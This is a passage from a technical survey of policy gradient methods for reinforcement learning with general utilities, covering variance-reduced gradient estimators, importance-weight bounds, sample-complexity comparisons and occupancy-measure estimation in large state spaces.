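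The first step in proving that first-order stationary policies are optimal doesn't require concavity if the utility is differentiable. This step shows that, to first order, the utility can't increase along any straight line in the polytope from such a policy's occupancy measure. With a tabular policy and a positive starting probability in every state, any suboptimal local maxima therefore come from the utility, not the policy's parameterization. Some nonconcave utilities have no such maxima. For example, the square of a positive return is convex, but it increases in the same directions as the return, so every first-order stationary policy is still optimal.

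## Reducing the variance of the gradient estimate

REINFORCE estimates the gradient from scratch after every step, even though a small step barely changes the policy. Variance-reduced methods keep the previous estimate and use new trajectories only to estimate how much the gradient has changed. For ordinary rewards, this lowers the number of trajectories needed to find an ε-stationary policy from order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ to order $\varepsilon^{-3}$. Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to general utilities in 2021, and Barakat and colleagues proposed a simpler algorithm in 2023.

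### Correcting the previous estimate

Suppose the agent has a gradient estimate $g_{j-1}$ for the parameters $\theta_{j-1}$ and then moves to $\theta_j$. It runs the new policy for $B$ episodes and sets

$$g_j=g_{j-1}+\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\widehat g(\tau_i;\theta_j)-\omega_i\,\widehat g(\tau_i;\theta_{j-1})\Big],$$

where $\widehat g(\tau;\theta)$ is the REINFORCE estimate from a single trajectory. The second term estimates the old policy's gradient from the new policy's trajectories, and the weight $\omega_i$ corrects for this mismatch. On average, the bracket equals the true change in the gradient. Both terms use the same trajectory, so most of their noise cancels, and the noise that remains shrinks as the two policies get closer. With separate trajectories for the two policies, the noise would add up instead.

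The same method works for visit frequencies and is easier to follow there. Take a process with one state, two actions and $\gamma=0$. The policy chooses action 1 with probability 0.80, but chose it 82 times in a batch of 100, so the estimate is 0.82. A gradient step then lowers the probability to 0.79. The agent draws 10 new actions, of which 8 are action 1. Each of those 8 contributes $1-0.80/0.79\approx-0.0127$, and averaging over all 10 draws changes the estimate by $-0.010$, which matches the true change. If only 5 of the 10 had been action 1, the corrected estimate would still be 0.814, while a fresh estimate from those 10 draws would be 0.5. A fresh estimate would need about 6,200 draws to be as precise as this method's estimate of the change from a single draw.

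The corrections do not reduce the original error of 0.02, and each one adds a little noise. An algorithm therefore has to start again with a large batch from time to time or gradually give its old errors less weight.

A nonlinear utility requires two running estimates, one for the gradient and one for the occupancy measure. The pseudo-reward depends on the occupancy measure, so if the agent estimated this measure from a small fresh batch at every step, the pseudo-reward would change a lot even when the policy hardly changed. The two terms in the gradient correction would then use very different pseudo-rewards, and their noise would no longer cancel.

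As a side effect, an estimated visit count can become negative. If the large batch contains no visits to a pair, its estimate starts at 0, and a correction after a step that makes the pair rarer can push it below 0. The logarithm in the entropy is undefined for negative values, so a smoothing constant has to be large enough to offset such errors. Clipping the estimate at 0 would also work, but neither algorithm does this.

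### Importance weights

An importance weight is the ratio of a trajectory's probability under one policy to its probability under another. The starting and transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel, and the agent can calculate the weight without knowing how the environment works. For the first $t+1$ actions of a trajectory from the new policy, the weight is

$$\omega_t=\prod_{h=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\theta_{j-1}}(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\theta_j}(a_h\mid s_h)}.$$

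Multiplying by the weight turns any expectation under the new policy into one under the old policy, so the weighted estimate is unbiased. The average weight is always 1.

The variance of the weights can be very large, however, because small differences between the policies multiply over a long trajectory. If the old policy chooses action 1 with probability 0.80 and the new one with probability 0.79, a trajectory with action 1 at all 100 steps has a weight of about 3.5. Large differences matter even in a single step. An action with probability 0.5 under the old policy and 0.001 under the new one gets a weight of 500, so the estimate depends heavily on whether this rare action occurs.

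With continuous actions, the variance of the weights can even be infinite. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each policy draws a single action from a normal distribution, and both distributions have the same mean. The policy that collects the data has a standard deviation of 1. If the other policy has a standard deviation of 1.2, the variance of the weights is 0.11. At 1.4 it is 2.57, and from $\sqrt2\approx1.414$ upward it is infinite.

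Earlier papers avoided this problem by assuming that one constant bounds the variance of the importance weights for every pair of policies the algorithm compares. The proofs need this bound because otherwise the corrections could be noisier than a fresh estimate, but nobody can check it in advance, since the algorithm chooses its policies as it learns. With this assumption, the original analysis of SVRPG, a variance-reduced method from 2018, gave a rate of $\varepsilon^{-4}$, no better than REINFORCE. A later analysis improved it to $\varepsilon^{-10/3}$, and SRVR-PG and several other algorithms then reached $\varepsilon^{-3}$. Some methods avoid importance weights by using second derivatives, and Paczolay and colleagues mention another that uses neither importance weights nor second derivatives but has a slower rate of $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$.

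### TSIVR-PG: large batches and short steps

Zhang and colleagues removed the assumption for softmax policies by limiting how far the parameters can move in one step. Their algorithm is called TSIVR-PG, for "truncated stochastic incremental variance-reduced policy gradient". It works in epochs of $m$ policy updates each:

1. Run the current policy for a large number $N$ of episodes. From these, compute the plain estimates described earlier: the visit counts $\lambda_0$, the pseudo-reward $r_0=\nabla F(\lambda_0)$ and the gradient $g_0$.
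2. Move the parameters by $\eta g_j$. If this step is longer than a fixed radius $\delta$, shorten it to length $\delta$ without changing its direction.
3. Run the new policy for a small number $B$ of episodes and correct the visit counts: $$\lambda_j=\lambda_{j-1}+\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\widehat\lambda(\tau_i)-\widehat\lambda_\omega(\tau_i)\Big].$$ Here $\widehat\lambda(\tau)$ contains the discounted visits in one trajectory, and $\widehat\lambda_\omega(\tau)$ contains the same visits, each multiplied by the importance weight up to that time.
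4. Compute the new pseudo-reward $r_j=\nabla F(\lambda_j)$.
5. Correct the gradient, using pseudo-rewards from earlier steps: $$g_j=g_{j-1}+\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\widehat g(\tau_i;\theta_j,r_{j-1})-\widehat g_\omega(\tau_i;\theta_{j-1},r_{j-2})\Big].$$
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the epoch has had $m$ updates, then start the next epoch from the latest policy.

Step 5 uses $r_{j-1}$ instead of $r_j$ because $r_j$ depends on the trajectories in the current batch. As shown earlier, using the same trajectories for the pseudo-reward and the gradient biases the estimate. The second term uses $r_{j-2}$ because $g_{j-1}$, the previous estimate, was computed with that pseudo-reward, so the term cancels $g_{j-1}$ on average. In the first correction of an epoch, both terms use $r_0$.

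Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of $g_j$ is at most

$$\frac{C_1}{N}+C_2\gamma^{2H}+\frac{C_3}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{j}\mathbb E\|\theta_i-\theta_{i-1}\|^2+C_4\,\mathbb E\|\theta_j-\theta_{j-1}\|^2.$$

The first term is the noise in the large batch, and the second is the error from cutting episodes off after $H$ steps. The third is the noise that the corrections have added since the epoch began, and the fourth is the error from the lagged pseudo-reward. The last two terms shrink with the square of the step length, so the estimate becomes more accurate as the policy updates get smaller.

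### Why short steps keep the weights small

In a general softmax policy, a preference $\psi(s,a;\theta)$, which may come from a neural network, takes the place of the single parameter $\theta_{s,a}$. Let $\ell$ now be a bound on how quickly any preference can change with $\theta$. If the parameters move by a distance $\alpha$, each preference changes by at most $\ell\alpha$. This changes the numerator of an action probability by a factor of at most $e^{\ell\alpha}$, and the denominator by at most the same factor. The ratio of the old and new probabilities is therefore at most $e^{2\ell\alpha}$, and for a trajectory of $H$ actions the bound is

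$$\omega\le e^{2H\ell\alpha}.$$

If each state-action pair has its own parameter, then $\ell=1$. With $H=100$, the bound grows quickly with the step length:

| Step length α | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.22 |
| 0.005 | 2.72 |
| 0.01 | 7.39 |
| 0.1 | about 490 million |

The theory for TSIVR-PG sets the radius to $\delta=1/(2H\ell)$, so no weight exceeds $e\approx2.72$. The variance of the weights is then also at most a constant times the squared step length. This second bound is needed because the noise in the corrections has to vanish as the steps get shorter, which a bound on the weights alone would not guarantee.

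The experiments used larger radii than the theory recommends. On Frozen Lake, where $H=200$ and the recommended radius is 0.0025, Zhang and colleagues used 0.01 for an ordinary reward and 0.09 for a nonlinear utility. These radii bound the weights by about 55 and $4\times10^{15}$, respectively. The actual weights were probably much smaller than the bounds, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

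### N-VR-PG: one trajectory per step

TSIVR-PG requires choosing two batch sizes, an epoch length, a step size and a radius. The algorithm of Barakat and colleagues, called N-VR-PG ("normalized variance-reduced policy gradient"), has no epochs and runs one episode per update. It replaces the large batches with momentum. With a mixing weight $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, and with $w_t$ for the importance weight of the whole trajectory, the updates are

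$$\lambda_t=\widehat\lambda(\tau_t)+(1-\beta_t)\big[\lambda_{t-1}-w_t\,\widehat\lambda(\tau_t)\big],$$

$$d_t=\widehat g(\tau_t;\theta_t,r_{t-1})+(1-\beta_t)\big[d_{t-1}-w_t\,\widehat g(\tau_t;\theta_{t-1},r_{t-2})\big].$$

The agent uses only the latest trajectory if $\beta_t=1$, and only corrects the previous estimate if $\beta_t=0$, as TSIVR-PG does within an epoch. Values in between multiply old errors by $1-\beta_t$ at each step. For finding stationary points, the paper sets $\beta_t=(2/(t+1))^{2/3}$, which falls from 1 at the first update to about 0.016 after 1,000, so the estimates rely on longer and longer histories.

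The agent then takes a step of length exactly $\alpha$ in the direction of $d_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac{d_t}{\|d_t\|}.$$

This normalisation keeps the importance weights below $e^{2H\ell\alpha}$ without a separate radius. The step size in the theory is $\alpha=\alpha_0/T^{2/3}$ for a run of $T$ updates. With $\alpha_0=1$, this gives a step size of 0.01 for 1,000 updates and 0.001 for about 31,600. At $H=100$ and $\ell=1$, the bound on the weights is then 7.4 for the shorter run and 1.22 for the longer one.

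A drawback of normalisation is that the agent takes a full step even near a stationary point, where the true gradient is tiny and the direction of $d_t$ may be mostly noise. The steps therefore have to be short from the beginning, and the designer has to decide in advance how long the run will be. In TSIVR-PG, by contrast, a smaller gradient gives a shorter step.

Barakat and colleagues also extend their method to Gaussian policies for continuous actions, under additional regularity conditions. This extension covers only ordinary rewards, because the occupancy measure cannot be stored in a table when there are infinitely many state-action pairs.

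### Comparing the guarantees

The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the smoothness conditions that all the methods share.

| Method | Goal | Trajectories | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | ε-stationary | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | Ordinary reward |
| SRVR-PG | ε-stationary | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | Ordinary reward, assumed bound on the weights' variance |
| TSIVR-PG and N-VR-PG | ε-stationary | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | Softmax policy |
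| TSIVR-PG | ε-optimal | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Softmax policy, concave utility, overparametrisation |
| N-VR-PG | ε-optimal | $\varepsilon^{-2/(4a-3)}$ with $a<1$ | The same |

Overparametrisation here means that the policy class can represent every policy and satisfies the local version of the invertibility condition from the previous section. An unrestricted softmax does not satisfy this condition.

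The settings of TSIVR-PG explain its rates. Zhang and colleagues choose $N=\varepsilon^{-2}$ and $B=m=\varepsilon^{-1}$. With ε = 0.01, an epoch has one batch of 10,000 trajectories and 99 batches of 100, or 19,900 in total. Finding a stationary point takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon=100$ epochs, which is about 2 million trajectories for 10,000 updates. REINFORCE would need about 10,000 trajectories for each of those updates, or 100 million altogether. These figures ignore constants, which may be very different for the two methods. (The published theorem counts the large batch once per update, which would give $\varepsilon^{-4}$, but the algorithm draws it only once per epoch.)

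If the utility is concave and the policy is overparametrised, each epoch roughly halves the distance to the best utility, apart from an error of order ε. About $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ epochs are therefore enough to reduce the distance to order ε. For ε = 0.01, this is 7 epochs, or about 140,000 trajectories.

An ε-optimal policy takes less data to find than an ε-stationary one. This is possible because a policy within ε of the best utility can have a gradient norm larger than ε. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the norm can be as large as $\sqrt{2L\varepsilon}$, which is 0.14 for $L=1$ and ε = 0.01.

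N-VR-PG also needs order $\varepsilon^{-3}$ trajectories to reach an ε-stationary policy. For ε = 0.01 this means about a million updates, 100 times as many as TSIVR-PG, although each uses only one trajectory. With the discount factor included, Barakat and colleagues give bounds of order $(1-\gamma)^{-6}\varepsilon^{-3}$ for their algorithm and $(1-\gamma)^{-25}\varepsilon^{-3}$ for TSIVR-PG. At $\gamma=0.9$, the factors in $1-\gamma$ are $10^6$ and $10^{25}$. They worked out the exponent 25 from intermediate steps in the older proof, which was not designed to keep it small, so the gap reflects the proofs more than the algorithms' performance.

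The guarantee of N-VR-PG for ε-optimal policies is weaker than the stated rate of $\varepsilon^{-2}$. The theorem uses steps of length $\alpha_0/(T+1)^a$ for some $a$ below 1 and bounds the shortfall in utility by a constant times $(T+1)^{-(2a-3/2)}$. Setting this bound equal to ε gives $T$ of order $\varepsilon^{-2/(4a-3)}$, where $2/(4a-3)$ is always above 2 and approaches 2 as $a$ approaches 1. For $a\le3/4$, the theorem does not guarantee convergence.

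Values of $a$ close to 1 also make the steps so short that the agent can hardly move. Every step has the same length, so over $T$ steps the parameters can move by at most $\alpha_0T^{1-a}$. The last column of the table shows this limit for a million steps and $\alpha_0=1$:

| $a$ | Exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ | Greatest distance in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 15.8 |
| 0.9 | 3.33 | 4.0 |
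| 0.95 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 2.08 | 1.15 |

Raising the probability of one of two actions from 0.5 to 0.99 requires moving the softmax parameters by about 3.25. With $a=0.99$ this would take about $10^{51}$ steps, a delay that the order notation in the theorem does not show. A larger $\alpha_0$ would help, but the error bound grows with $\alpha_0^2$. Barakat and colleagues note that steps of length $\alpha_0/t$ do give $\varepsilon^{-2}$, up to logarithmic factors. Setting them correctly requires knowing constants of the problem, so this version loses the advantage of needing less tuning.

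For problems with explicit constraints, Lin and colleagues cite a method that needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples. Its guarantee covers both the utility and the constraint violation of the final policy.

### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues first tested TSIVR-PG with ordinary rewards, against REINFORCE and three earlier variance-reduced methods. They used an 8×8 version of Frozen Lake and two control tasks, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm). They ran each method 10 times on Frozen Lake, with one parameter per state-action pair, and 50 times on the control tasks, with small neural networks. The large batches had 25 trajectories on CartPole and 100 on the other two tasks, and the small batches had 5 on CartPole and 10 on the others.

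All the methods eventually came close to the best return. REINFORCE was the slowest and TSIVR-PG the fastest on every task. The step sizes came from a grid search, which gave TSIVR-PG larger ones than its competitors on Frozen Lake and Acrobot. Truncation may make larger steps safe, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of larger steps from that of better gradient estimates.

A second experiment tested the $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rate, under which the shortfall in return should fall as one over the square root of the number of episodes, giving a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. The experiment used Frozen Lake with an ordinary reward, where the optimal return is 0.4146. It kept the number of epochs fixed and increased $N$, with $B=m=\sqrt N$. The fitted slope over 10 runs was −0.496. This agrees closely with the theory, but simple averaging of noisy data often gives a slope of −0.5 too,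 and the test covered only one small environment.

In the experiment described earlier on rewarding visits to rare states, which uses a nonlinear utility, Zhang and colleagues compared TSIVR-PG only with the mixture method of Hazan and colleagues. They reduced that method's planning step to a single policy gradient step, so the baseline was weaker than the algorithm Hazan and colleagues analysed.

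Barakat and colleagues repeated this experiment with N-VR-PG, using the published code and 20 random seeds. N-VR-PG improved somewhat faster than TSIVR-PG and the mixture method, but all three ended at similar levels, with overlapping interquartile ranges. On CartPole with an ordinary reward, N-VR-PG performed about as well as TSIVR-PG and was slightly faster between 250 and 500 episodes. These results support the claim that the simpler algorithm performs nearly as well.

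Neither paper compares its algorithm with the plain chain-rule estimator on a nonlinear utility, so the experiments don't show how much variance reduction helps in the setting these algorithms were designed for.

### Other approaches from 2026

Paczolay and colleagues control the weights by changing how the agent collects data instead of limiting its steps. The agent still has the old policy, so it can run that policy again. For each trajectory in a small batch, their algorithm DEF-PG tosses a coin to decide whether to run the old policy or the new one. It then computes each policy's importance weight relative to the 50–50 mixture:

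$$\omega_{\text{old}}=\frac{p_{\text{old}}(\tau)}{\tfrac12p_{\text{old}}(\tau)+\tfrac12p_{\text{new}}(\tau)},\qquad \omega_{\text{new}}=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{\tfrac12p_{\text{old}}(\tau)+\tfrac12p_{\text{new}}(\tau)}.$$

Neither weight can exceed 2, however different the policies are. In the earlier example, where an action has probability 0.5 under the old policy and 0.001 under the new one, the weight falls from 500 to just under 2. This technique, defensive importance sampling, already existed in statistics. DEF-PG restarts with a large batch at random times, on average once every $N$ updates. With a single trajectory for each correction, it averages about two trajectories per update.

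DEF-PG finds an ε-stationary policy with on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ trajectories and needs no assumption about the variance of ordinary weights. The proof assumes that the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ is bounded, which generally fails for Gaussian policies, so the theorem doesn't cover the infinite-variance example above. The theorem also applies only to ordinary rewards. The same mixture would keep the weights in an occupancy estimate below 2, but a proof for general utilities would have to account for the changing pseudo-reward.

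Paczolay and colleagues also ask whether $\varepsilon^{-3}$ is the best possible rate for reaching a stationary point. In their simplified model, the learner sees rewards and the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta$, but not states or actions. If each query gives a noisy gradient for one policy, no algorithm can do better than $\varepsilon^{-4}$ in the worst case. If a query gives noisy gradients for two policies, and their difference shrinks as the policies get closer, the limit is $\varepsilon^{-3}$. A real agent also sees states and actions, so these limits do not strictly apply to it, but they suggest that the improvement from $\varepsilon^{-4}$ to $\varepsilon^{-3}$ comes from comparing two policies on the same data.

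Ganesh and Aggarwal find an ε-optimal policy with roughly $\varepsilon^{-2}$ trajectories and no importance weights. They combine the multi-level estimator described earlier, which has low bias but high variance, with the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly each change in the parameters affects the action probabilities. The algorithm takes roughly $\varepsilon^{-2}$ short steps, each using only a logarithmic number of trajectories, and the noise averages out across steps. If the second derivatives of the utility also change gradually, ordinary batches can replace the multi-level estimator, with about $1/\varepsilon$ steps and $1/\varepsilon$ trajectories per step.

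Ganesh and Aggarwal call their guarantee the first optimal one for policy gradient methods with concave utilities of several returns. TSIVR-PG had already reached the same exponent in 2021, under different assumptions, for finite state and action spaces, where the two kinds of problem are equivalent. Ganesh and Aggarwal's proof requires the Fisher matrix to stay well away from singular, so that every change in the parameters has a noticeable effect on the policy. A softmax with one parameter per state-action pair violates this condition because some changes in its parameters leave the policy unchanged. The condition can hold for some Gaussian policies, but if the policy class cannot represent the optimal behaviour, there is an additional error that more data does not remove.

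## Estimating occupancy in large state spaces

The methods in the previous sections count visits, which requires a table with one entry per state-action pair. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. One robot on a 10×10 grid has 100 possible positions, but four robots have 100 million joint positions.

Counts would still be poor estimates even if the agent saved memory by storing only the states it has visited. Suppose a policy visits a million states equally often, each with frequency $10^{-6}$. In a sample of 1,000 states, the agent will hardly ever see the same state twice, so it estimates a frequency of 0.001 for almost every state in the sample and 0 for the rest. If the utility is entropy, a visited state gets a pseudo-reward of about 5.9 instead of 12.8. Even if half of the states were ten times as common as the other half, nearly all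 the counts would still be 1, so the agent could not tell common states from rare ones.

The remedy is to fit a function with far fewer parameters than states, so that data from one state also informs estimates for similar ones. This is routine for value functions but harder for occupancy measures.

### A recursion that runs backwards

The Bellman equation averages over next states, which the agent can sample by acting. The reward it receives plus $\gamma$ times its current estimate of the next state's value can therefore serve as a sample of the equation's right side. Updating one estimate using another is called bootstrapping.

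The corresponding equation for occupancy is the flow equation. Let $\lambda(s)$ be the discounted visits to $s$, and let $P^\pi(s'\mid s)$ be the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy. Then

$$\lambda(s')=\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s}P^\pi(s'\mid s)\,\lambda(s).$$

This sum runs over the states that come before $s'$. Its weights do not generally add up to 1, so it is not an expectation that the agent can sample by taking a step from $s'$. The agent could record which states it came from, but how often it came from each one depends on the occupancy measure it is trying to estimate. Barakat and colleagues give this as one reason the usual bootstrapping algorithms do not apply here.

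*Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* nevertheless proposes a bootstrapped rule. After a step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the agent updates

$$\lambda(s_t)\leftarrow\lambda(s_t)+\eta\big[\rho(s_t)+\gamma\lambda(s_{t+1})-\lambda(s_t)\big].$$

On average, the estimates stop changing when

$$\lambda(s)=\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^\pi(s'\mid s)\,\lambda(s').$$

Here the sum runs over the states that come after $s$. This is the Bellman equation for a reward of $\rho(s)$, so the rule estimates a value function instead of an occupancy measure. The two agree if the policy is as likely to go from $s$ to $s'$ as from $s'$ to $s$ for every pair of states, but not in general.

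The two-state process shows how far the rule's estimate can be from the true occupancy. Suppose $\gamma=0.8$ and the agent starts in state 1, moves to state 2 with probability 1/4 at each step, and then stays there. The true occupancy is 2.5 for each state. The rule correctly gives 2.5 for state 1, but for state 2 it gives $\lambda(2)=0+0.8\,\lambda(2)$, so its estimate is 0. An agent maximising entropy with this estimate would treat state 2 as unvisited, although it spends half of its discounted time there.

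The printed algorithm also uses a uniform distribution in place of $\rho$. The estimate for every state then tends to $1/(|S|(1-\gamma))$, whatever the policy. For a policy that moves to state 2 at once and stays there, the true occupancies are 1 and 4, but the algorithm gives 2.5 for both.

The paper's convergence proof covers a different procedure, which applies the flow equation to all states at once. That procedure converges because each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, but it requires the transition probabilities.

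A forward recursion can still be useful if the agent fixes in advance what to count. As shown earlier, the expected visits to one chosen state-action pair are an ordinary return, so the agent can learn them as a value function. Covering every pair would take $|S||A|$ value functions, which is no improvement on a table. But if a few features are enough to describe the occupancy measure, the agent needs only a few value functions.

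### Linear regression on features

In 2023 Barakat and colleagues proposed approximating the occupancy measure by a weighted sum of $m$ features,

$$\lambda(s,a)\approx\langle\phi(s,a),\omega\rangle.$$

The designer chooses the features $\phi$, for example polynomials in the state variables, and the agent finds the weights $\omega$ by linear regression. For each policy, it repeats three steps $K$ times:

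1. Draw a state from the starting distribution $\rho$ and an action uniformly at random.
2. Run the policy for one episode and add up the discounted visits to that pair. Call the result $\widehat\lambda$.
3. Update $\omega\leftarrow\omega-2\beta\big(\langle\phi(s,a),\omega\rangle-\widehat\lambda\big)\phi(s,a)$, where $\beta$ is a step size.

The agent averages the weights over the $K$ steps and evaluates the pseudo-reward at the fitted occupancy measure. It then runs REINFORCE on $N$ new episodes, using the pseudo-reward from the previous iteration. It needs pseudo-rewards only for the state-action pairs in those episodes, so it never fills in a table of all pairs.

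However, the regression data carry little information because most episodes never reach the pair drawn in step 1. With 10,000 pairs that the policy visits equally often and $\gamma=0.99$, the average value of $\widehat\lambda$ is 0.01, and nearly all individual values are 0.

After $T$ policy updates, the average squared gradient norm is at most of order

$$\frac1T+\frac1N+\frac1K+\gamma^{2H}+\varepsilon_{\text{approx}},$$

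where $H$ is the episode length. To bring the norm itself down to ε, the agent needs $T$, $N$ and $K$ of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, or about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes in total. For ε = 0.1, this means 100 updates with 200 episodes each, ignoring constants. The last term, $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$, is the squared error of the best possible weights. More data cannot reduce it, so the guarantee never gets below a gradient norm of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}}$.

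The theorem also requires every state to have a starting probability of at least some $\rho_{\min}>0$, because the regression measures its error only at states drawn from the starting distribution $\rho$. If every run starts in the same state, a perfect fit there does not ensure a good fit at other states. Since the starting probabilities sum to 1, $\rho_{\min}$ cannot exceed $1/|S|$. In 2025 Barakat and colleagues traced the proof and found that the constants in the bound grow with $1/\rho_{\min}$, which is at least 10,000 for 10,000 states. The guarantee therefore still depends on the number of states, even though the method avoids a table.

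They also argue that squared error is a poor way to compare distributions over many states. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million states, and a candidate assigns twice the correct probability to half of them and zero to the rest. Each probability is off by $10^{-6}$, so the mean squared error is only $10^{-12}$, even though the candidate excludes half of the states. A regression would have to be extremely accurate to distinguish the two distributions. The likelihood of the data under the candidate, by contrast, is zero if the sample contains even one state from the excluded half.

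### Maximum likelihood with a parametric density

The normalised occupancy measure is a probability distribution, so the agent can estimate it by maximum likelihood. This is the approach of PG-OMA (policy gradient with occupancy measure approximation), the 2025 algorithm of Barakat and colleagues. The designer chooses a family of distributions $p_\omega$ over states with $m$ parameters, such as a softmax over the outputs of a neural network. In each iteration, the agent does the following:

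1. Collect $n$ independent samples from the state distribution $d$. To get one sample, run the policy, stop after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, and keep the last state.
2. Choose $\omega$ to maximise the average of $\log p_\omega(s_i)$ over the sampled states.
3. Set $\widehat d(s,a)=p_\omega(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ and evaluate the pseudo-reward there. The agent knows its own policy, so it only has to estimate the state distribution.
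4. Run $N$ new episodes and take a REINFORCE step with this pseudo-reward.

The theory assumes that the family contains the true occupancy measure, that the parameters are bounded, and that small changes in them change the distribution only slightly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the absolute errors then sum to at most

$$6\sqrt{\frac{12\,m\,\log(2\lceil Bn\rceil/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $B$ depends on the bounds in those assumptions. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of parameters $m$, and the number of states can enter only through the logarithm. The constants are large. With $m=100$, $B=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, guaranteeing a total error of 0.1 takes about 100 million samples.

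PG-OMA finds an ε-stationary policy with on the order of $m\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples. If the utility is concave, it also finds an ε-optimal policy at this rate, and the guarantee applies to the last policy rather than a mixture of policies. Variance-reduced tabular methods have better rates, $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for stationarity and $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for optimality, but they require an estimate for every state-action pair. PG-OMA also fits the density from scratch after every policy update. Barakat and colleagues suggest keeping successive policies close so that the agent can reuse earlier fits.

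Two of the assumptions can reintroduce a dependence on the size of the state space. The guarantee of ε-optimality requires an overparametrised policy, with as many parameters as the set of occupancy measures has dimensions. For 10,000 states and five actions, that is 40,000 parameters.

The guarantees also depend on how quickly the pseudo-reward changes with the occupancy measure. For smoothed entropy, this rate grows with the number of states, because more states require a smaller smoothing constant. With 10,000 states and a smoothing error of at most 0.01, this rate is about $10^6$. The bound on the squared gradient norm multiplies the squared estimation error by the square of this rate, about $10^{12}$.

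#### Experiments with PG-OMA

The experiments tested learning from demonstrations. The objective was an ordinary reward minus a KL penalty for deviating from the expert. The first set used a 10×10 grid with a 6×6 area of lava in the middle. One, three or four agents started in different corners, and each received a reward only when it reached the opposite corner. The baseline was a policy gradient method that estimated occupancy by counting visits in 100 episodes.

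Barakat and colleagues describe the three versions as having $10^2$, $10^3$ and $10^4$ states. Three agents on 100 cells have a million joint positions, and four have 100 million, so it is unclear how they got these figures. Across five random seeds, count-based estimation worked fairly well in the smallest version, but PG-OMA did much better in the two larger ones. PG-OMA also remained effective with demonstrations that earned about half of the optimal return.

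The second set used continuous states. In a cooperative navigation task, the baseline divided each of the four numbers describing an agent's position and velocity into 20 intervals, giving 160,000 cells. It ignored the relative positions of landmarks and other agents, so its poor results reflect missing information as well as the limits of counting. In a battle between three allied units and four enemies in the video game StarCraft II, counting was intractable and there was no baseline.

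These experiments are a proof of concept, and Barakat and colleagues do not claim state-of-the-art results. The implementation differs from the method in the theorems because it also trained a discriminator network and used settings from PPO, a policy gradient algorithm. The theory covers only finite state spaces, and the paper's conference poster lists continuous ones as future work.

### Using the structure of the transitions

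PG-OMA assumes that a chosen family contains the occupancy measure of every policy that comes up in training. For some environments, this follows from the dynamics. In a low-rank decision process, the transition probabilities have the form

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\psi(s')\rangle$$

for two feature vectors of moderate length. Substituting this into the flow equation gives

$$\lambda(s')=\rho(s')+\Big\langle\gamma\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,\phi(s,a),\ \psi(s')\Big\rangle.$$

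A single short vector now replaces the sum over all predecessors. If the agent knows $\psi$ and $\rho$, it can calculate the visits to any state from this vector alone.

Huang, Chen and Jiang used this structure in 2023. Their method assumes that $\psi$ is known, estimates occupancy from data that may not cover the whole environment, and can collect more exploratory data. It applies to convex reinforcement learning, but Lin and colleagues note that it has no computationally efficient way to search for the best policy.

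Exploration matters because policy gradient methods only get information about states that the current policy reaches. Neither the regression method nor PG-OMA explores deliberately. In 2025, Moreno and colleagues addressed this with an algorithm for unknown environments that has near-optimal regret. It needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes, but it uses tables, so its computation grows with $|S||A|$.

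Lin and colleagues aim to combine exploration with efficient computation in large state spaces. Their framework, OCUPO (optimistic concave utility policy optimization), assumes a bilinear decision process,

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top M\,\psi(s'),$$

in which both sets of features are known and only the matrix $M$ is unknown. With a million states and ten actions, a full transition table has $10^{13}$ entries. With 100 features of each kind, $M$ has only 10,000. The agent needs more prior knowledge than in the method of Huang and colleagues, which doesn't require $\phi$.

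### One iteration of OCUPO

The part of the utility for step $h$ of an $H$-step episode is $f_h(\lambda_h)$, where $\lambda_h(s,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at that step. The first version, OCUPO-On, starts with a uniformly random policy. In each iteration, it runs the current policy for $N$ new episodes and then goes through four stages.

**Transition model.** The agent estimates $M$ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients. With $\Psi=\sum_s\psi(s)\psi(s)^\top$, the expected value of $\psi(s')^\top\Psi^{-1}$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

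$$\phi(s,a)^\top M\Big[\sum_{s'}\psi(s')\psi(s')^\top\Big]\Psi^{-1}=\phi(s,a)^\top M.$$

Each observed transition therefore gives an unbiased, though noisy, observation of $\phi(s,a)^\top M$.

**Pseudo-reward.** Let $\omega_h$ be the average feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ at step $h$ under the current policy. By the flow equation,

$$\lambda_h(s,a)=\pi_h(a\mid s)\;\omega_{h-1}^\top M\,\psi(s)\qquad\text{for }h\ge2.$$

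The agent estimates $\omega_{h-1}$ by averaging the features it saw at step $h-1$. It clips the resulting estimate of $\lambda_h(s,a)$ to $[0,1]$ and evaluates the derivative of $f_h$ at the clipped value.

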